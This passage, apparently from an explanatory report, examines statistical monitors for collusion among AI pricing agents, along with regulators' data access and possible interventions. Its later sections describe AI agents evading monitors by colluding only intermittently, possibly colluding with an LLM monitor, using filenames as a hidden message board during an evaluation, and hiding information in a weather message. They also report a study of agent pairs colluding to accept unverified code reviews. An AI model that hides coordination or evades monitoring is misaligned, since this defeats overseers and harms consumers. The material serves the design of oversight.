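b = number of player-action pairs / accepted risk of a false alarm

For three players with five actions each, it is 15/0.05 = 300.

Suppose one player could gain η per round by switching to another action. The monitor does not know η, so it averages the product over all bet sizes from 0 to 1. Gauthier and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds before an alarm is then at most

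12 [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5] / η²

With a threshold of 300, the bound is about 11,800 rounds for a gap of 0.1 and 1,160 rounds for a gap of 0.3. If prices change every 15 minutes, the first is about four months and the second about 12 days. The bound is very conservative. In one simulated two-player game with a gap of 0.05 and an accepted risk of 10%, a fixed bet of 0.1 raised the alarm after about 775 rounds on average, while the bound for averaged bets is about 40,700 rounds.

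The researchers also simulated that game at equilibrium, 300 times for each of 12 combinations of bet size and accepted risk. The false alarm rate was below the accepted risk in all 12.

Large games have many player-action pairs, which raises the threshold and delays alarms. A second version of the test limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged pairs that are mistakes. When k pairs look suspicious at once, each has to reach only b/k. Gauthier and colleagues compared the versions in a 20-player game of rock-paper-scissors, which has 60 pairs. They also tried screening, which uses the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious pairs and tests only those on later rounds.

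| Rule, at an accepted risk of 20% | Average rounds before an alarm |
|---|---|
| Limit on any false alarm | 2,025 |
| Limit on any false alarm, after screening | 1,438 |
| Limit on the false discovery rate | 1,248 |
| Limit on the false discovery rate, after screening | 802 |

Fifteen of the players chose all three moves equally often, as the equilibrium requires, and five chose rock 60% of the time. Most alarms flagged the 15 unbiased players. With so much rock in the population, an unbiased player could gain about 0.05 per round by switching to paper, slightly more than a biased player could. The alarms were correct that the flagged players could do better, but most of those players had not upset the equilibrium, so an investigator who began with them would usually examine the wrong ones.

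### The blind spot

This test misses collusion that is itself an equilibrium. Suppose two sellers in the price-matching market choose a strategy afresh at every meeting. There are four seller-strategy pairs, so the threshold at a 5% risk of a false alarm is 4/0.05, or 80. Profits are divided by 4 to put them on the right scale. A seller that keeps matching against an undercutter earns 0 when undercutting would have earned 2, so X is −0.5. With a bet of 0.5, the stake grows by a quarter per meeting and passes 80 after 20 meetings. When both sellers match, each earns 4 when undercutting would have earned 3, so the stake on undercutting shrinks by an eighth per meeting, to 0.07 after 20 meetings.

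The test raises an alarm about a seller that loses money in a competitive market, but not about two sellers that keep the price high. It may also raise one when collusion breaks down, because some sellers then temporarily do worse than they could.

The result depends on what the monitor counts as an action. In Carissimo and colleagues' market, a seller at the monopoly price earns 4.5 and could earn 8 in that round by undercutting. If the actions are the seven possible prices and the monitor looks at one round at a time, a bet of 0.5 leads to an alarm after 32 rounds, because a single-round calculation leaves out any later punishment for undercutting. This version requires knowledge of demand and costs, and it would also flag sellers that charge too much by mistake.

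A monitor can also test directly whether sellers follow a stated competitive policy. Gauthier and colleagues designed such a test for games whose circumstances change from round to round. The monitor specifies the probability of each action in each situation under the policy, and under an alternative that it suspects. After every action it multiplies the evidence by

probability of the action under the alternative / probability under the policy

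Suppose competitive sellers charge the high price 10% of the time and colluding sellers charge it 50% of the time. Each high price multiplies the evidence of collusion by 5, and each low price multiplies it by 0.56. With three sellers and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 3/0.05 = 60, and the evidence against a colluding seller would reach it within about 11 rounds on average.

In a simulated soccer game, the researchers made an attacker more timid than the policy allowed. Halving the size of this deviation roughly quadrupled the time to detect it, as their theory predicts. The same pattern held in a predator-prey simulation where the monitor was not given the size of the deviation and averaged the evidence over several possible sizes.

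The monitor needs costs and demand to work out the competitive policy, and errors in that policy cause false alarms. If higher costs led honest sellers to charge the high price 30% of the time, the evidence against them would tend to grow, and the monitor would eventually raise an alarm. The equilibrium test has a similar weakness, because it needs the payoffs of actions that nobody took, which in practice would come from a simulator. It also assumes that each round's play is an independent draw from fixed probabilities, which is false for agents that react to the previous round, such as matchers.

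### Changes that come later

Gauthier and colleagues assume that any deviation is present from the start. If the deviation comes later, the monitor will already have lost most of its stake. After 200 meetings in which both sellers match, the stake on undercutting is below 10⁻¹¹. If one seller then started to undercut while the other kept matching, the stake would take 140 meetings, instead of 20, to reach 80.

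Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet in every round. One of their two basic versions keeps only the most successful bet:

new evidence = E × max(old evidence, 1)

The evidence can no longer fall far below 1. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm in the same example comes 31 meetings after the change. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a false alarm will eventually happen. The average wait for one is at least 1,000 rounds.

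One demonstration of e-detectors used the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010 to 2018. The threshold allowed an average of at most one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after he returned to the team. The only assumption about the scores was that no game would end with a margin above 80 points. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with a proven limit on false alarms for many problems in which the analyst cannot specify the distribution of the data. This makes them suitable for markets of AI agents, whose behaviour rarely follows a standard distribution.

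One false alarm in 1,000 rounds may still be too many, because a regulator that checked 200 markets every day at this threshold could get a false alarm every five days.

### How often an alarm is right

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose 5% of quarters precede a harmful shift, and a detector raises an alarm in 80% of those quarters and in 10% of all others. Of 1,000 quarters, 50 precede a harmful shift. The detector catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 quarters, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are right.

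| Case | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 30% |
| Detector catches every shift | 34% |
| False alarms in 5% of other quarters | 46% |
| False alarms in 2% of other quarters | 68% |
| Original detector, but only 1% of quarters precede a shift | 7% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the few shifts still missed. The last row matters because the 5% is only an assumption. Nobody knows how often markets of AI agents move into harmful equilibria.

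A regulator with 200 such markets would get about 27 alarms a quarter. Eight would be correct, and two shifts would go undetected. Acting on every alarm makes sense only if the benefit of a correct intervention is at least 2.4 times the harm of a mistaken one. A second check can justify responses that would do more harm if mistaken. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its errors are independent, an alarm from both is correct 77% of the time, but requiring both catches only 64% of shifts. Two statistics from the same price record would often be wrong together, so a simulation of the algorithms in use or an examination of one firm's records would be a better second check.

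### Who can see the data and who can act

A platform or exchange can see every offer and sale on its own site and can change its rules quickly. It usually cannot see sellers' costs, their sales elsewhere or the model behind each agent. It may also earn more when prices are high, which gives it a reason to ignore an alarm.

Model providers know which customers use their models and when an update is coming, but each sees only its own part of the market. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, a study of AI agents by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. Data from these three companies could therefore show which model many of the agents run. Online shops may come to know less, because they lose access to data on users' behaviour when purchases go through an agent,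 as the authority's press release on the opinion, *AI agents*, warns.

Competition authorities can examine behaviour across companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). The CMA can investigate openly or covertly, offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and now grants leniency to firms that report an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

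The main British ban on collusion covers agreements and concerted practices between firms, but a harmful equilibrium can arise without either. The CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether firms had an understanding. This power fits the problem best, because a payoff table gives evidence of incentives rather than intent. The OECD suggests that authorities may need to assess how firms design, govern and oversee their algorithms instead of relying only on explicit intent. It adds that autonomous agents will make it harder to decide who is responsible.

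Recent cases mostly concern firms that allegedly shared data. *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, reports that the CMA opened an investigation on March 2, 2026 into whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar. In the United States, Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports another proposed settlement with a large landlord in the Justice Department's case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software. A department official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Such cases can produce detailed evidence about one tool, but only after someone has become suspicious.

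Oversight of consumers' own agents is at an earlier stage. When Meta launched Muse in Britain on November 24, 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to personal agents, so companies must give clear information and offer fair terms. It is working on these agents with the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications. The Autorité tested how two agents recommend products and cite sources, and it recommends pilot projects for technical analysis.

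To estimate strategy shares, a monitor needs regular records of each agent's offers, operator and model, as well as cost data from at least a sample of firms. Neither the CMA's article on collusion nor the Autorité's press release describes a regular supply of such data. Financial authorities may be closer to having this supply, because they can often obtain the balance sheets that Scholl and colleagues recommend for tracking each strategy's wealth.

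### Changing the rules and steering the mix

An alarm is useful only if some response to it can change how the market develops. In the supply-chain competition, even a fivefold rise in storage costs did not stop early buying, so whoever monitors the market should simulate a new rule before relying on it.

A fee on matchers in the price-matching market shows why a mild response can fail. With a fee of f per meeting, the share above which matching spreads moves from two thirds to

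(2 + f) / 3

A fee of 0.5 raises it to 83%, so a market with 90% matchers would still drift towards high prices. With a fee of 1, undercutting earns more than matching at every mix of the two.

The regulator could drop the fee once the share is clearly below two thirds, because undercutting will then continue to spread without it. At the speed estimated earlier, a fee of 0.5 would bring the share from 75% down to two thirds in about seven and a half weeks. A fee of 1 would take three weeks and cost sellers slightly less in total. From a starting share of 90%, a fee of 1 would take almost 19 weeks.

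In such steering, the regulator chooses the size and length of an intervention using a fitted rule for how the population's mix of strategies changes. The results depend on how accurate the rule is. Agents may all respond at once, as they did in Qian's experiment, so the regulator should compare the mix observed in the first weeks with the forecast and adjust the plan.

A fee on matching would be hard to defend, because matchers also copy price cuts. Slowing sellers' access to rivals' prices could work better. An undercutter would then keep its extra customers longer and earn more than 3 against a matcher. If it earned more than 4, the high-price state would no longer be an equilibrium. But buyers would still need to see current prices, and sellers could probably collect those prices too.

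Another option is to limit how many sellers in a market use the same model. The CMA urges care when a firm uses the same algorithm as a competitor, and cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents, and more diverse ones, reduced the risk of collusion. A limit would also reduce the damage an update could do, since updating a model that runs 30% of sellers can directly shift the mix by at most 30 percentage points. But diversity does not guarantee low prices, as Lee found in markets with both Gemini and Claude agents.

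### Agents that adapt to the monitor

Agents may change their behaviour to avoid an alarm. In the example where competitive sellers charge the high price 10% of the time, a seller that charged it 25% of the time would escape, because the evidence for the 50% alternative would tend to shrink. Averaging over many alternatives addresses this problem, but an agent could also try to avoid an alarm by behaving well for long periods and colluding only occasionally.

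*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows a trade-off between protecting against such behaviour and limiting false punishments. In its model, players agree to cooperate, test one another's actions, and switch permanently to punishment when the evidence of cheating is strong enough. One version tests continuously, which limits the total risk of punishing an innocent player but deters only deviations that follow the same pattern in every round. The other tests separate blocks of rounds, which deters deviations of any kind but sets no overall limit on false punishments. A monitor faces the same choice and could run both, with the block test triggering only minor responses. Colluding firms could also use these tests, since the cooperation that the tests protect need not benefit buyers.

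In the August 2026 blog post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that adding a language model to watch for bad behaviour will not solve the problem while that behaviour still earns a high reward. The agents may learn to misbehave more subtly, or even collude with the monitor. Copies of one model can also fail together, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

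One of Anderson's examples is a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used filenames as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again, which shows that a disruption can fail to end coordination. The incident does not show that the agents could have evaded OpenAI's monitoring systems, because OpenAI had deliberately switched them off for these evaluations.

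The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather. A monitor that only reads messages could miss information hidden this way. Tests based on prices and profits don't depend on how the agents communicate.

### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

Removing the reward for collusion may not end it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work on code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the channel between them was too small to carry it. Accepting usually earned a reward, so pairs learned to accept short summaries instead. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

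The study saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models, then continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
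| Reward continues, penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, but once collusion had started, it could continue without the reward. Only a complete memory wipe ended it in all three models.

Replacing one agent was not enough either. With the reward off, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. With the reward on, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 GPT runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model, which is further evidence that diversity alone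 is a weak safeguard.

These agents were not setting prices. Their rule was impossible to satisfy, so accepting a summary was a fairly reasonable adaptation. Each continuation lasted at most five episodes. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but new agents there did not reliably start out competing, so the tests could not distinguish persistent collusion from ordinary inertia. The selected pairs had all begun to collude within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

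Still, the results give a regulator reason to keep measuring behaviour after removing an incentive. An agent's memory could help keep prices high in a way that payoffs do not capture. Sellers or their providers could wipe that memory, but they would also lose useful records of customers and costs.

Fixing the cause worked without a wipe. Cahyono enlarged the channel so that complete logs fitted, then planted faulty work, which the colluding agents accepted in only 2 of 135 cases. The closest equivalent in a pricing market would be a rule that makes undercutting profitable again, such as slower access to rivals' prices. Nobody has tested whether agents with a long history of high prices would respond as quickly.
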